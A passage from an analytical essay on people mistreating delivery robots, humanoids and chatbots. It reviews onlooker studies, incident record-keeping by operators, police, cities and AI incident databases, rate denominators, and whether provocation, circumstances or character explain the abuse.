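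Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea, studied imitation among customers in *Witnessing robot mistreatment* (2025). According to *How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?* (2025), his team ran controlled tests in which more than 500 volunteers watched short videos of customers and service robots. The results suggested that watching a customer mistreat a robot could affect how people wanted to behave in two ways, which could occur together. It could make rudeness seem more acceptable, which Gong calls behavioural contagion, and it could make the robot seem like a victim, which led to empathy and a wish to help.

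Gong found that humanlike features, such as expressive eyes and a natural voice, strengthened empathy and made people less willing to be rude. People with a stronger moral identity, meaning that being moral was more central to how they saw themselves, were less likely to copy the rudeness they witnessed and more concerned for the robot.

Gong measured how willing people were to be rude or to help, rather than what they did, so his results may not carry over to a real hotel lobby. Participants also watched a video, which is easier than deciding whether to confront another customer in a queue.

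Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), an article sponsored by Gong's university, calls this the first empirical evidence that onlookers can shape norms about treating service robots. That seems overstated, because Yamada and colleagues had already linked children's abuse of a robot to other children's behavior. Gong also told Willing (2025), in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*, that disrespect toward robots could make people more willing to mistreat employees. Testing this prediction would mean measuring how the same customers treat staff afterwards.

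His finding about humanlike features seems to conflict with Ouellette's, possibly because he studied onlookers and she studied potential attackers. A face might make a bystander more likely to object even if it does little to stop someone who has decided to kick a robot.

There is some evidence of kindness in people's actions as well as their intentions. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes an Imperial College London study in which people playing a virtual ball game tended to include an AI bot that was being left out. Older participants responded more strongly to the unfair treatment. Passing a ball on a screen takes almost no effort and offends nobody, so it is much easier than stopping an attack.

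### Anger at filmed abuse

Experiments with filmed abuse mostly suggest that people do not generally condone robot abuse, even though many clips of attacks include laughter and get millions of views. Bushwick, in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, describes early work by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, who showed people videos of someone torturing or coddling a human, a small green robot or a green box. Viewers reacted emotionally to the robot's treatment, but Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, note that emotional and neural responses were stronger when the victim was human.

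Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues, in *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, found a similar gap among 417 people, most of them young adults. Each watched an 11-second video in which a man thrust either a human or a Nao robot against a table, then suffocated the victim with a plastic bag and a rope. The videos distressed viewers overall, but those who saw the robot reported less distress and sympathy.

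Men found the abuse more amusing when the victim was a robot, while the other participants showed no such difference. Amusement also correlated with hostile sexism and with the belief that some social groups should rank above others. Viewers with these attitudes thought the victim could feel more pain, so they weren't amused merely because they thought it couldn't suffer. This suggests that lasting attitudes affect how people react to watching abuse, but it doesn't show whether those viewers would commit any.

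Witnesses may also disapprove of the abuse without intervening. In the online study by Sanoubari and colleagues, most participants described mistreating a robot as wrong, but they were less willing to intervene for a robot than for a human.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a robot's human likeness affects these reactions. They showed 201 people one of three videos, chosen at random and each about 35 seconds long, while software analysed the viewers' faces through their webcams. Viewers also rated their emotions and answered open questions.

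| Robot | Treatment in the video | Self-reported anger | Self-reported guilt | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | A person breaks off its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged robot | People laugh at, kick and push it | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid Unitree G1 | People laugh at, kick and push it | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest, yet it provoked angry expressions most often. Yang and colleagues conclude that an unsettling appearance does not suppress the urge to protect a robot, and that human likeness strengthens it. The results for guilt are less clear than they suggest, because the humanoid and the spider did not differ significantly when compared directly. Viewers averaged less than half an angry expression each, so a few people who frowned repeatedly could account for much of the difference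 in facial anger between robots.

The videos differed in the type of abuse as well as the robot. In the two videos that made people angrier, the abusers were laughing, and viewers may have been reacting to the laughter. Some who watched the spider lose its legs thought it was a test of how well it could walk without them. Filming the same people kicking and laughing at all three robots would remove this difference. Viewers also had no chance to protect the robots, so "protective responses" here means feelings and opinions.

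Many viewers of the spider video condoned the treatment. In a second paper on the same participants, Yang and colleagues quote one who said, "Sure, you can do whatever you want to it. It's a robot." Viewers of the other two robots more often criticised the abusers' character, although many still opposed giving robots legal protection. Among those who put more weight on tradition, authority and group loyalty, about 40% supported some form of protection. People's moral outlook affected how they explained their reactions but had no significant effect on how angry they said they were.

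### Comments on YouTube

YouTube commenters' reactions are more spontaneous than those of people recruited for an experiment. Tolj and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, analysed 103,413 comments on 13 videos of people mistreating robots. The videos included Boston Dynamics demonstrations, clips of a man harassing delivery robots in the street, and footage of children attacking a humanoid. Six language-analysis programs labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral.

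Sentiment was mostly negative, but in this study negative comments included those sympathetic to the robot. Three of the six programs were large language models instructed to label sympathy, sadness and moral condemnation as negative, and enjoyment of the abuse as positive. These models classed only about 10% to 17% of the comments as positive. "Poor robot" and "stop bullying" were common phrases in the negative comments.

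Under the instructions, the negative label covers not only condemnation but also jokes about robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge, along with other references to dystopian science fiction. The positive label has a similar problem, since its most frequent phrase was a quotation from *The Simpsons* welcoming "our new overlords", which doesn't indicate approval or disapproval of kicking robots.

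All six programs agreed on only 26.5% of the comments. The negative comments in this subset contained no science-fiction references and were mainly sympathetic. But requiring agreement removed much of the sarcasm and mixed feeling that even two human readers found hard to classify.

The type of robot made very little difference to sentiment. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was always below 0.1 for robot type and sentiment. Even cart-shaped delivery robots attracted sympathy, with commenters writing "poor Austin" 224 times about one of them. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' findings on human likeness, but delivery robots with names and LED eyes may already be humanlike enough to arouse sympathy. The videos also differed in what the abusers did and why.

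Two Boston Dynamics demonstrations account for about 61% of the comments. In one, an employee tests Atlas by pushing it with a hockey stick. Viewers who object to that would probably object to an attack in the street too, but some may have been joking about a test they knew was harmless.

People who comment on such videos are also a small, self-selected group. The Atlas video had about one comment for every 865 views, so the comments don't show how most viewers reacted.

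## How incidents are recorded and counted

Clips of attacks are a poor guide to how often people attack robots. The kick that toppled an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia in March 2026 became public because a karaoke trolley's security cameras recorded it. On an empty street, it might have left a trace only in the operator's logs. Any claim that such attacks are common or rare depends on someone's records of incidents and on a denominator, such as the number of trips, passers-by, messages or users.

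### Researchers' video

The most complete source is video that researchers film and code act by act. It shows the people who left the robot alone as well as those who hit it, which let Yamada and colleagues compare the two groups of children in the Osaka mall. But someone has to watch all the footage, so such studies tend to cover one robot in one place. The video also leaves out anything that happened off camera, including what a child's friends said on the way to the robot.

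Asking people for consent to film can change how they behave, so Blair and colleagues only took notes in the church. But a note-taker can look in only one direction at a time and can't replay an incident to check who started it.

Researchers' aims also affect which incidents get recorded. A team studying abuse has reason to choose a place where abuse is likely, such as a corridor full of bored children. Teams studying something else have little reason to write abuse up. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that many problems with robots in public go undocumented because academic publishing doesn't encourage papers on negative results or lessons learned. Researchers mostly pass this experience on as anecdotes. The published studies could therefore overstate abuse, because they come from places where it was likely, or understate it, because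 a team studying navigation may never mention that people attacked its robot.

### Operators' logs and cameras

Delivery companies have far more data than any researcher. Zach Rash, chief executive of Coco, says remote staff always monitor his company's robots as they navigate (CleanTechnica, 2025). Such a company could count trips without incidents as well as trips with them. Its records are probably better for some acts than others, since a robot's sensors can easily detect a fall or a blocked path but may not register an insult.

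In April 2026, Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve, said in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that problems such as kicking, riding and defacing occurred on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. A few days later, he said in Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026) that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries, or 0.11%, had been incomplete.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. If somebody kicks a robot over and a passer-by sets it upright, the food can still arrive, and that trip would count toward the 1% but not the 0.11%. The 11 failures also include falls and infrastructure problems that nobody caused on purpose, so 0.11% is at most the share of those deliveries that people prevented, not an abuse rate. With only 11 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 0.05%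 to 0.2%.

"Less than 1%" is only an upper limit, so it could mean 900 incidents or nine. It also seems to be a share of trips, in which case three separate people kicking a robot on one delivery would count once, and an attack on a parked robot wouldn't count.

Ahti Heinla, who runs Starship, told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries. That is easy to believe, because a company notices when a robot is missing. He also said that people interfere with the robots so rarely that Starship doesn't track interference as a major metric. Starship would presumably notice a large rise in repair bills, but if it doesn't keep a careful count, it can't know how rare the milder incidents are.

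Rash called abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business". He was comparing the robots with the rental scooters he saw as a student in Los Angeles, which people kicked over or threw into trees and which he said would "evaporate in a week". Kicks can be immaterial to an operator even when they are common, if its robots are sturdy enough. Kashani told Semafor that Serve's robots are "built to handle being kicked over" and that cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool".

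These companies also have a financial reason to give low figures. Khederian (2026), in *Bear Cave Raises Red Flags On Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, reports that Serve's shares fell in March after an investment newsletter warned that community resistance could limit the company's revenue. According to the newsletter, Serve had lost about $80 million in a year on revenue of roughly $2 million. Kashani's figures may still be accurate, and the head of a listed company takes a legal risk if he misleads investors. But he chose which figures to release and gave no breakdown by city, hour or type of incident.

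Outsiders can seldom check such figures. Koebler (2023), in *Coco delivery robot reports (Mayor's Office)*, used California's public records law to ask for any incident reports about Coco's robots, but such a request covers only what the company has already given to a public body. After the bus shelter crashes in Chicago, the companies explained what happened based on their own reading of their data. According to GRASP Lab, Serve said three sensors had failed at once, while Coco blamed dim light and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter. Both explanations reflect poorly on the companies, so they are easier to believe than a company's claim that almost nobody kicks its robots.

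### Police and city files

Police record an attack only if somebody reports it and an officer decides to write it up. Serve told Semafor that it doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless there is danger. Starship reported the graffiti on its robots in Sheffield. If people vandalised both companies' robots equally often, the police would still know more about the attacks on Starship's.

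Reports don't necessarily lead to cases either. Philadelphia police told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were not investigating the two incidents of March 2026 (*Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots*, 2026). The charge they mentioned, criminal mischief, covers property damage in general, so a yearly total of such charges wouldn't show how many involved robots. Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots on the pavement like pedestrians, but the police didn't suggest that kicking one could be an assault.

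Police records can be a poor match for what happened, as Carolyn Marvin's arrest shows. Sottile reports that she regularly blocked robots, but the police arrested her once. They cited her for disorderly conduct, so a search of citations for vandalism would miss her. The original call was for "criminal mischief involving a robot", although she hadn't damaged the robot.

City governments can collect more, especially where companies need a permit. Chicago lets Coco and Serve operate under a pilot programme, and the city's records for 2025 include four incidents that look like people mistreating robots. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that a Coco robot was "recovered" from a canal in July and that three Serve robots were "flipped" in December. Only one of the flipped robots, Valerie, was making a delivery. The other two, Cassius and Sandra,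 were stationary, so a count of disrupted trips would have missed them.

The words "recovered" and "flipped" don't show who or what was responsible. People probably flipped the three robots that were overturned in one month. It is less certain that someone put a robot in the canal, because a robot that can drive through a glass bus shelter could presumably also drive into water.

The two companies' robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago pavement that year. Serve's average delivery in Atlanta is under a mile, according to Egypt Independent. If Chicago's trips are about a mile long, the robots made roughly 30,000 trips, or fewer if the mileage includes empty journeys. At a rate of 1%, 30,000 deliveries would produce 300 incidents, far more than the one flipped robot. Either the true rate is well under Serve's 1% limit, or most incidents are never reported to the city, or both. A company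 has little reason to report a kick that did no damage.

Residents' complaints about the same pavements, by contrast, mostly concern harm done *by* robots. In December 2025 Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its 311 line for complaints and service requests. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition to pause the programme, included an optional incident field on his own form. By February the form had collected about 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked pavements, according to Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). For all of 2025, the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city.

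Robertson's form probably attracts people who already dislike the robots. The companies have the opposite bias, and may not count a blocked pavement as a safety incident. One man told the Chicago Tribune that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. A Serve representative said that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. A form for recording kicks to robots would have similar trouble establishing what happened, particularly because the people who kicked them would rarely fill it in.

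### Clips and news reports

An incident enters the public record if somebody films it, posts the clip and finds an audience. This favours attacks that are violent, funny or done for the camera. View counts measure audience size, so the nearly 2.5 million views of the Sacramento attack are all of one attack on one robot.

Even a low rate of abuse can supply a steady stream of clips when there are many robots. In June 2026, Kashani wrote in *Building Robots in Public* that Serve's robots travel farther each day than the walk from New York to Los Angeles, roughly 2,800 miles. At Chicago's rate of four incidents in 30,000 miles, a fleet covering 2,800 miles a day would have about 11 incidents a month. A viewer who saw all 11 might reasonably conclude that Americans often attack delivery robots, even though nearly every trip would have passed without an attack.

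One person can also produce a lot of footage, so the number of videos may reflect how often that person films. William Gude swears at delivery robots that get in his way in Hollywood and posts videos of their mistakes on a TikTok account with nearly half a million followers. He told Business Insider that he had argued with one that morning, but he says the account is mostly in good fun, and he sometimes sets fallen robots upright. His shouting counts as robot abuse under a definition that includes insults, but it causes no damage for an operator to repair.

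It isn't always clear what to count as an incident. Jag Gonzalez, who rescued a robot, told The Business Times that he had been "seeing this abuse so much", but he found that robot already lying on its face and didn't see how it got there. The kicking he saw three hours later was certainly abuse. His account would therefore add one incident to a count of what he saw happen, or two to a count of robots he found in trouble.

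News reports add a risk of double counting, because several outlets may describe the same clip in slightly different words. Coverage also depends on what editors think is new. They probably won't report the fiftieth time someone kicks a robot in a city, so coverage could fall while abuse rises.

### Databases of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents are mostly designed to record harm done by AI systems, rather than attacks on robots. There was still no agreed definition of an AI "incident" in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), but the definitions in use all treat AI as the source of the harm. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system.

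The AI Incident Database, a public archive, covers damage to property, including delivery robots. But *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Most attacks on robots don't qualify as incidents under this test, because a kick would dent a remote-controlled cart just as badly. Obstructing a robot usually doesn't qualify either, because the guide excludes ordinary inconvenience, and a robot that stops for a person is using a safeguard as designed.

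Some abuse of machines would count as an incident under the guide because it harms people. The people who got the chatbot Tay to post racist messages harmed others through its output, and the guide covers deliberate misuse. The case of the two men who trapped a woman in a Waymo might also qualify, because the car did not drive on, which helped them harass her.

In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page listed three incidents: one robot rolled through a crime scene, another collided with a Waymo, and a third smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. The page listed Serve as a harmed party only in the Waymo collision. It did not include the three Serve robots that people flipped over in Chicago, though attacks may appear elsewhere in the database.

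The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) dates the bus shelter crash to 22 March and the entry itself to 4 July, more than three months later. It lists pedestrians, road users and transit system operators among those harmed. The only report attached to the entry is a news story about an advertisement in which the robot apologised.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with a looser definition. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, including harm to property. Read literally, this could cover a kicked robot, since the company's use of the robot on a public pavement indirectly led to the damage. The definition seems to have been written to cover harm to people or things other than the AI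 system, but its wording leaves unclear whether damage to the robot itself counts.

The monitor takes its events from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, so it can't include an attack that no news outlet covered. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events.

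The models also make mistakes. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* summarises reports of a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone, but the machine-written explanation beneath it discusses humanoid robots and states that no harm has occurred. If the software doesn't reliably identify injuries to people, it will be hard to predict how it will classify a report of someone kicking a robot.

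The two projects also count events differently. Editors of the AI Incident Database attach a new article about an old event to the existing entry. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Sottile's article about Marvin came out 17 days after her arrest, so the OECD's monitor could have counted the arrest twice, if it included the case at all.

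Chicago's file is the closest of these records to a register of harm done to robots, and it contains four cases. Finding few attacks in incident databases would therefore be very weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### One rate, several denominators

Serve's figure of under 1% can sound reassuring or alarming depending on whether incidents are counted per trip or per encounter with a passer-by. Less than 1% of 100,000 trips means fewer than 1,000 incidents. If 200 people pass the robot on each trip, there are 20 million encounters and less than one incident per 20,000 of them. The 200 is an assumption, and the real number must vary enormously between a suburb and a city centre.

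Counting per robot makes more sense for the robot's owner. Suppose each robot makes 100 deliveries a month, or about three a day. Fewer than one in 100 deliveries involves an incident, so each robot would average less than one incident a month. Serve says its average delivery takes about 18 minutes, so the rate per hour of delivery can also be calculated.

| Denominator | Assumption | Upper limit implied by Serve's figure |
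|---|---|---|
| Trips | None | 1 in 100 |
| Encounters with passers-by | 200 people per trip | 1 in 20,000 |
| Hours spent delivering | 18 minutes per trip | 1 in 30 |
| Robots | 100 trips per robot per month | 1 per robot per month |
| A city with 100 robots | The same | 100 per month |

In a city with as many robots as Chicago had in early 2026, a hundred incidents a month would be about three a day. It would be fair for residents to call that a lot, and for the company to reply that almost everyone who passes a robot leaves it alone.

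The rate per encounter is the most relevant for judging how people behave, but also the easiest to misread. If everyone were equally likely to misbehave, a person who met five robots a day would misbehave less than once in about 11 years. But a few people may be responsible for most incidents, and a group attack involves several people at once. Serve's figure isn't detailed enough to distinguish these possibilities.

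The Serve figure of one in 20,000 is also not comparable with the rough estimate that one in five children physically abused Robovie in an Osaka mall. The Osaka estimate covers children who entered the robot's area, often with friends and time to spare, while the Serve calculation includes everyone who walks past, even people looking at their phones. A child who spends ten minutes with a robot has many more chances to hit it than a commuter who passes it in two seconds.

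### Messages and users

Chat logs record nearly every event, but researchers have to choose between human readers, who are slow, and software that often fails to identify who or what an insult is aimed at. The operator also decides who can see the logs.

Even if every message were scored correctly, the share of abusive messages would not show how many people are abusive. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each send 100 messages. If ten users send only abuse and the rest send none, 1% of messages are abusive. The share is also 1% if every user sends exactly one abusive message.

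| Share that is abusive | Ten users send only abuse | Every user sends one abusive message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations | 1% | 10% |
| Users | 1% | 100% |

A newspaper could report that 1% of messages to each of two chatbots are abusive, even if ten persistent users send all the abuse to the first and many people occasionally lose their temper with the second. Banning ten accounts would end the abuse of the first chatbot, but for the second, the company would do better to find out what keeps annoying people.

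The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. A family may share one voice assistant, so a polite parent and a child who enjoys swearing at it can look like one user who swears only some of the time. Someone with three accounts can be counted three times.

The share of users counted as abusive also depends on how long researchers observe them. If every message had an independent 1% chance of being abusive, about 10% of users would have sent at least one abusive message after ten messages, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. A company that reported how many of its users had *ever* been abusive would see the figure rise month after month, even if users' behavior had not changed.

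## Provocation, circumstances or character

We know almost nothing about how people who attack robots in the street treat other people. Twitter offers more evidence, because people who insult a robot there also leave plenty of other messages. Strait and colleagues used those messages to test whether people who abuse robots are more abusive in general.

### Forty Twitter users

Sophia and Bina48 are humanlike robots with their own Twitter accounts. Strait and colleagues collected 9,497 tweets that mentioned them, and a research assistant who did not know the research questions labeled 1,648 of these as abusive or not abusive. The researchers discarded replies to other users, tweets they couldn't decipher, and all but one tweet from each person. That left 884 tweets, from which they randomly drew 10 abusive and 10 inoffensive ones for each robot, written by 40 people in total.

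They then collected the 25 tweets each person had posted before that tweet and the 25 posted after it. They marked each of these 2,000 tweets as abusive or not, using a broad definition that ranged from threats of violence to calling somebody stupid. A second coder independently marked a tenth of them, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of .86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

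The people who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of their surrounding tweets, compared with 3% for the others.

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Here the difference was 12 percentage points. The standard deviation was 15 points for the abusers and 5 for the others, which combine to about 11.2, giving a d of 1.07. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But with only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the true difference could be fairly modest. Strait and colleagues add that their study had a 95% chance of detecting the effect, but they calculated this from the effect they had already found, so it adds no further evidence.

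The abusers also differed a lot. Their standard deviation was as large as their average, and nobody can post fewer than zero abusive tweets. A few very abusive people therefore probably raised the average, while several others were hardly worse than the comparison group.

Two details of the method could have exaggerated the gap. Strait and colleagues don't say whether the coders knew which of the 40 people had abused a robot, and a coder who knew might judge an ambiguous joke more harshly. They also don't say whether they removed other tweets to the same robot. If they didn't, someone who repeatedly insulted Sophia but was polite to everyone else would look generally abusive.

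Even if the gap is real, it could reflect a lasting trait or a passing bad mood, as the researchers say. The dates of the tweets would help to decide between them, but the paper doesn't give them. Fifty tweets might take a heavy user a day and an occasional user a year. If the abusers' other insults were spread over many months, character would be the better explanation, because a bad mood seldom lasts that long. If they came within a few hours of the insult to the robot, the person may just have been in a bad mood.

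Strait and colleagues conclude that abusing robots is not necessarily a general tendency and has to do with individual differences in antisociality. An antisocial minority could plausibly account for the lowest estimate they cite, which is 8% for physical abuse of the robot in the Osaka mall. But it could hardly account for the supervised classroom trial they also cite, in which nearly 40% of students abused a virtual agent, often in sexual terms.

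### Rudeness to Siri

In *If humans bully robots there will be dire consequences*, Smith (2019) quotes Kate Darling, who compared being mean to Siri with being rude to a waiter and advised against a second date with someone who does it. Darling was pointing to research that links people's empathy to how they treat robots, and the Twitter study seems to support her.

In a larger study, *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people. They expected to find a connection between people's general politeness and their politeness to digital assistants, but found none. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn't make you a jerk* (2019) reports that some of the people who were angriest with Siri scored among the highest for being nice to children and pets. Shouting at a device was also unrelated to being dissatisfied with life.

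With 274 participants, a correlation near zero would normally rule out a true correlation much above 0.12. But that applies only to what the researchers measured, and people don't judge their own kindness reliably. The participants were also all college students.

The two studies can both be right, because they measured different behaviour. Burton and Gaskin studied terseness, such as giving a curt order without saying "please". Alexa doesn't need a "please", and Gaskin found that when his five-year-old daughter said it, the device had trouble processing the request. Leaving it out is sensible, but efficiency doesn't explain sending a sexual threat to a robot's public account. Darling's advice may therefore be good if the date threatens Siri but unfair if the date only snaps at it.

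Burton attributed the rudeness to a lack of consequences, since an assistant stays cheerful whatever anyone says to it. This would apply to kind and unkind people alike, which fits his results. The explanation fits the Twitter study less well, because Sophia and Bina48 were about as unlikely to retaliate against the 20 polite users as against the 20 abusive ones.

### Sadism, cynicism and impulsiveness

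Other personality research mostly measures attitudes toward machines rather than abuse of them, and people who dislike robots do not necessarily abuse them. According to Genetic Literacy Project, a 2022 survey of 659 high school students found that those who were cynical about AI were not necessarily cynical about people. *The Coming of a Brave New World* reports that people high in psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness, tended to have more negative feelings about robots.

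In *Troll story*, sadism and psychopathy predicted people's motivation to troll others online, sadism more consistently. This could be relevant to the users who taught Tay to post racist messages, since they were provoking an audience of humans. It is less relevant to somebody who swears at a chatbot in private, where nobody else gets upset.

*Exploring the Dark Tetrad in Human–GenAI Relationships* (2025) directly addresses the abuse of AI companions. The dark tetrad is sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The journal has since issued an expression of concern because the article reports ethical approval from a Chinese university that does not employ the author, and the university has not replied to requests to confirm the approval. The concern is about the approval rather than the data, but it would be unwise to rely on the results while the investigation continues.

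The most useful evidence comes from Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), who studied provocation and character together. In their first online experiment, 175 people used an error-free chatbot, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used a chatbot that made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, and impulsive people were more likely than others to become aggressive once frustrated.

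The researchers randomly varied how humanlike the chatbot was, but not how frustrated or impulsive the participants were. They also tested the working and broken chatbots in two separate experiments. The errors probably still contributed to the abuse, since real users often swear at a model that has just given them bad code.

### Comparing the cases

Four explanations recur across the cases. The machine may have provoked the person directly. Circumstances such as companions, alcohol, anonymity or a lack of supervision may have made the abuse easier. The person may have had a grievance against what the machine stands for, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Or the person may have a character that leads to abuse in many settings.

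| Explanation | Supporting cases | Contrary cases | Cases that cannot test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation by the machine | Hospital robot on busy wards; Li Gordon-Washington's kick; faulty chatbots | Cookie thieves in New Zealand, who acted before the robot had dealt with them | hitchBOT; the K5 knocked over in 2017 |
| Permissive circumstances | Children in Osaka; unguarded cookies; anonymous users of SimSimi | Students who abused a virtual agent under supervision; Carolyn Marvin, who stayed put in front of police | Most clips of street attacks |
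| Grievance | Marvin; graffiti in Sheffield; taxis burned at protests | Children in Osaka; the pair in Philadelphia who set their robot upright | Sacramento, where the caption may have been for show |
| Character | Abusive Twitter users; impulsive chatbot users | Students who were rude to Siri but said they were kind to people | hitchBOT, Pepper and the K5, since the attackers' past conduct is unknown |

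A contrary case counts against an explanation of that case only. Marvin's protest does nothing to show that supervision is useless with seven-year-olds.

Provocation is the easiest explanation to check when there is a record, because the machine must have done something first. But people may attack a different machine from the one that provoked them. The subtitle of *The AI Double Standard* (2024) is *Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One*. Someone cut off by a delivery robot might kick another robot days later, and a witness to the kick would call it unprovoked.

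Permissive circumstances are a weak explanation because some can almost always be found afterwards. If a man kicks a robot in front of a crowd, we can say the crowd encouraged him, and if the street was empty, we can say nobody was there to stop him. An explanation that fits both cases would not have predicted either one. The Osaka evidence is stronger than the rest because the researchers used their observations to forecast abuse, programmed the robot to act on the forecast, and saw abuse fall.

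The method of attack can be better evidence of a grievance than a slogan. Smith mentions homeless people who threw a tarpaulin over a security robot in a car park and smeared barbecue sauce on its lenses. Both acts stop a robot from watching people, as someone who objected to surveillance would want. Someone who was only drunk or bored would have been just as satisfied with kicking it.

Character is the hardest of the four to test because it requires information about the person from some other time, which news reports seldom include. Most mention, at best, a criminal charge, and a charge for one attack on one robot is not evidence of the attacker's other conduct.

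### Most people walk past

Most people do not abuse robots even in circumstances where others do, which may seem puzzling if circumstances explain the abuse. Hundreds of students walked past the cookies in New Zealand, and Serve's robots finish the vast majority of their trips without interference. BBC Science Focus describes a company where new employees all had the same internal chatbot to help them, and one abused it so much more than the others that a colleague asked whether this was a matter for human resources.

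The few people who attack robots may still have the same character as the majority who don't. Suppose everyone had the same 1 in 20,000 chance of attacking a robot each time they passed one. If 100,000 commuters each passed robots 1,000 times in a year, about 4,900 would attack at least once. More than 95,000 would not attack at all that year, despite being equally prone to it.

Repeat attacks would point to character. In this example, only about 120 of the 4,900 attackers, or one in 40, would attack more than once. If an operator found that a quarter of its attackers did so, something lasting would have to set them apart, but it could be their circumstances rather than their character. A man who walks home from the same bar every Friday might attack the robot repeatedly because he is drunk whenever he meets it, and he might stop if the bar closed.

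Delivery companies may have the footage to check this, but none has published such a study. It may be better that they haven't, because they would have to recognise the same faces on different days, which is close to what the plaintiffs in the Chicago lawsuits already accuse them of doing.

Some abusers also turn kind, like the person in the Osaka mall who mistreated the robot and later helped it. This fits better with the view that a character trait changes how often somebody does something than with the idea that cruel people abuse robots and decent people don't. Even the abusive Twitter users posted inoffensive messages 85% of the time.

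### Children, protesters and chatbot users

There may be no single explanation for "robot abuse" because the term covers people who have little in common. The children in Osaka were curious, had friends with them and had no adult in charge. Marvin obstructed robots by herself, out of a considered objection to what companies do to workers. A profile that averaged her with the children would not accurately describe either.

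Chatbot users are different again, partly because nobody can see them. Louise Remond, a clinical psychologist whom Smith interviewed, says that anonymity leads people to say things they would never say if others could identify them. Anonymity can explain why users are ruder on one service than on another, but not why some anonymous users are ruder than others.

People who swear at voice assistants also have mixed reasons. Rijhwani and Edwards (2023), in *'Hey Siri, You're Dumb!'*, asked 185 people about their spontaneous outbursts and sorted the reasons into five groups, which included frustration with the assistant, personal problems and curiosity. Somebody who shouts at Alexa after a bad day at work is venting anger that the machine didn't cause, as was the man who kicked Pepper, if he told the police the truth about the shop assistant.

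Some insults may not be hostile. Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that they can be playful or a harmless way to release tension. They point out that amateur developers have published free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner, which people presumably install because they find it funny. A log would record the owner's insulting reply as abuse, but neither an antisocial character nor the absence of a supervisor would be a sensible explanation for it.

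Grouping people by type also helps with prevention. Having an adult nearby may be enough to protect a robot from children, but an adult didn't stop Marvin, and a police officer only moved her. Fixing a chatbot's errors should reduce swearing by frustrated users, but not by people who open the app to swear at it.

### When both matter

Brendel and colleagues' results suggest that it may be a mistake to ask what share of abuse is due to character. For example, suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are impulsive and the rest are calm. When the chatbot works, 1% of each group swear at it. When it keeps making errors, 5% of the calm users and 25% of the impulsive ones swear at it, or 9% of all users.

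Repairing the chatbot would cut the rate of abuse from 9% to 1%, so errors seem to cause 89% of the abuse. Replacing every impulsive user with a calm one would cut the rate to 5%, so impulsiveness seems to cause 44%. The two shares add up to 133% because much of the abuse happens only when an impulsive user encounters an error, and both calculations count that abuse in full.

Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Researchers who tested only the working chatbot would find that personality made no difference, while those who tested only the broken one would find that impulsive users were five times as likely to swear. The second group might overlook the errors as a cause because every user had encountered them.

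In the Temple University experiments, a questionnaire measuring people's tendency to dehumanise others predicted aggression inconsistently. This could be because the experiments varied the reason for harming a delivery robot, and the tendency may matter only when people have certain reasons. But nobody has shown this, and an unreliable questionnaire could produce the same pattern.

People also partly choose their circumstances. Someone who enjoys provoking others may seek out friends who laugh at it, drink with them and go looking for a robot late at night. If that person then kicks the robot, the companions and the alcohol may be the immediate cause, but the person's character helped bring those circumstances about. Random assignment in a laboratory removes this choice, which makes causes easier to identify but leaves out one way character contributes to aggression.

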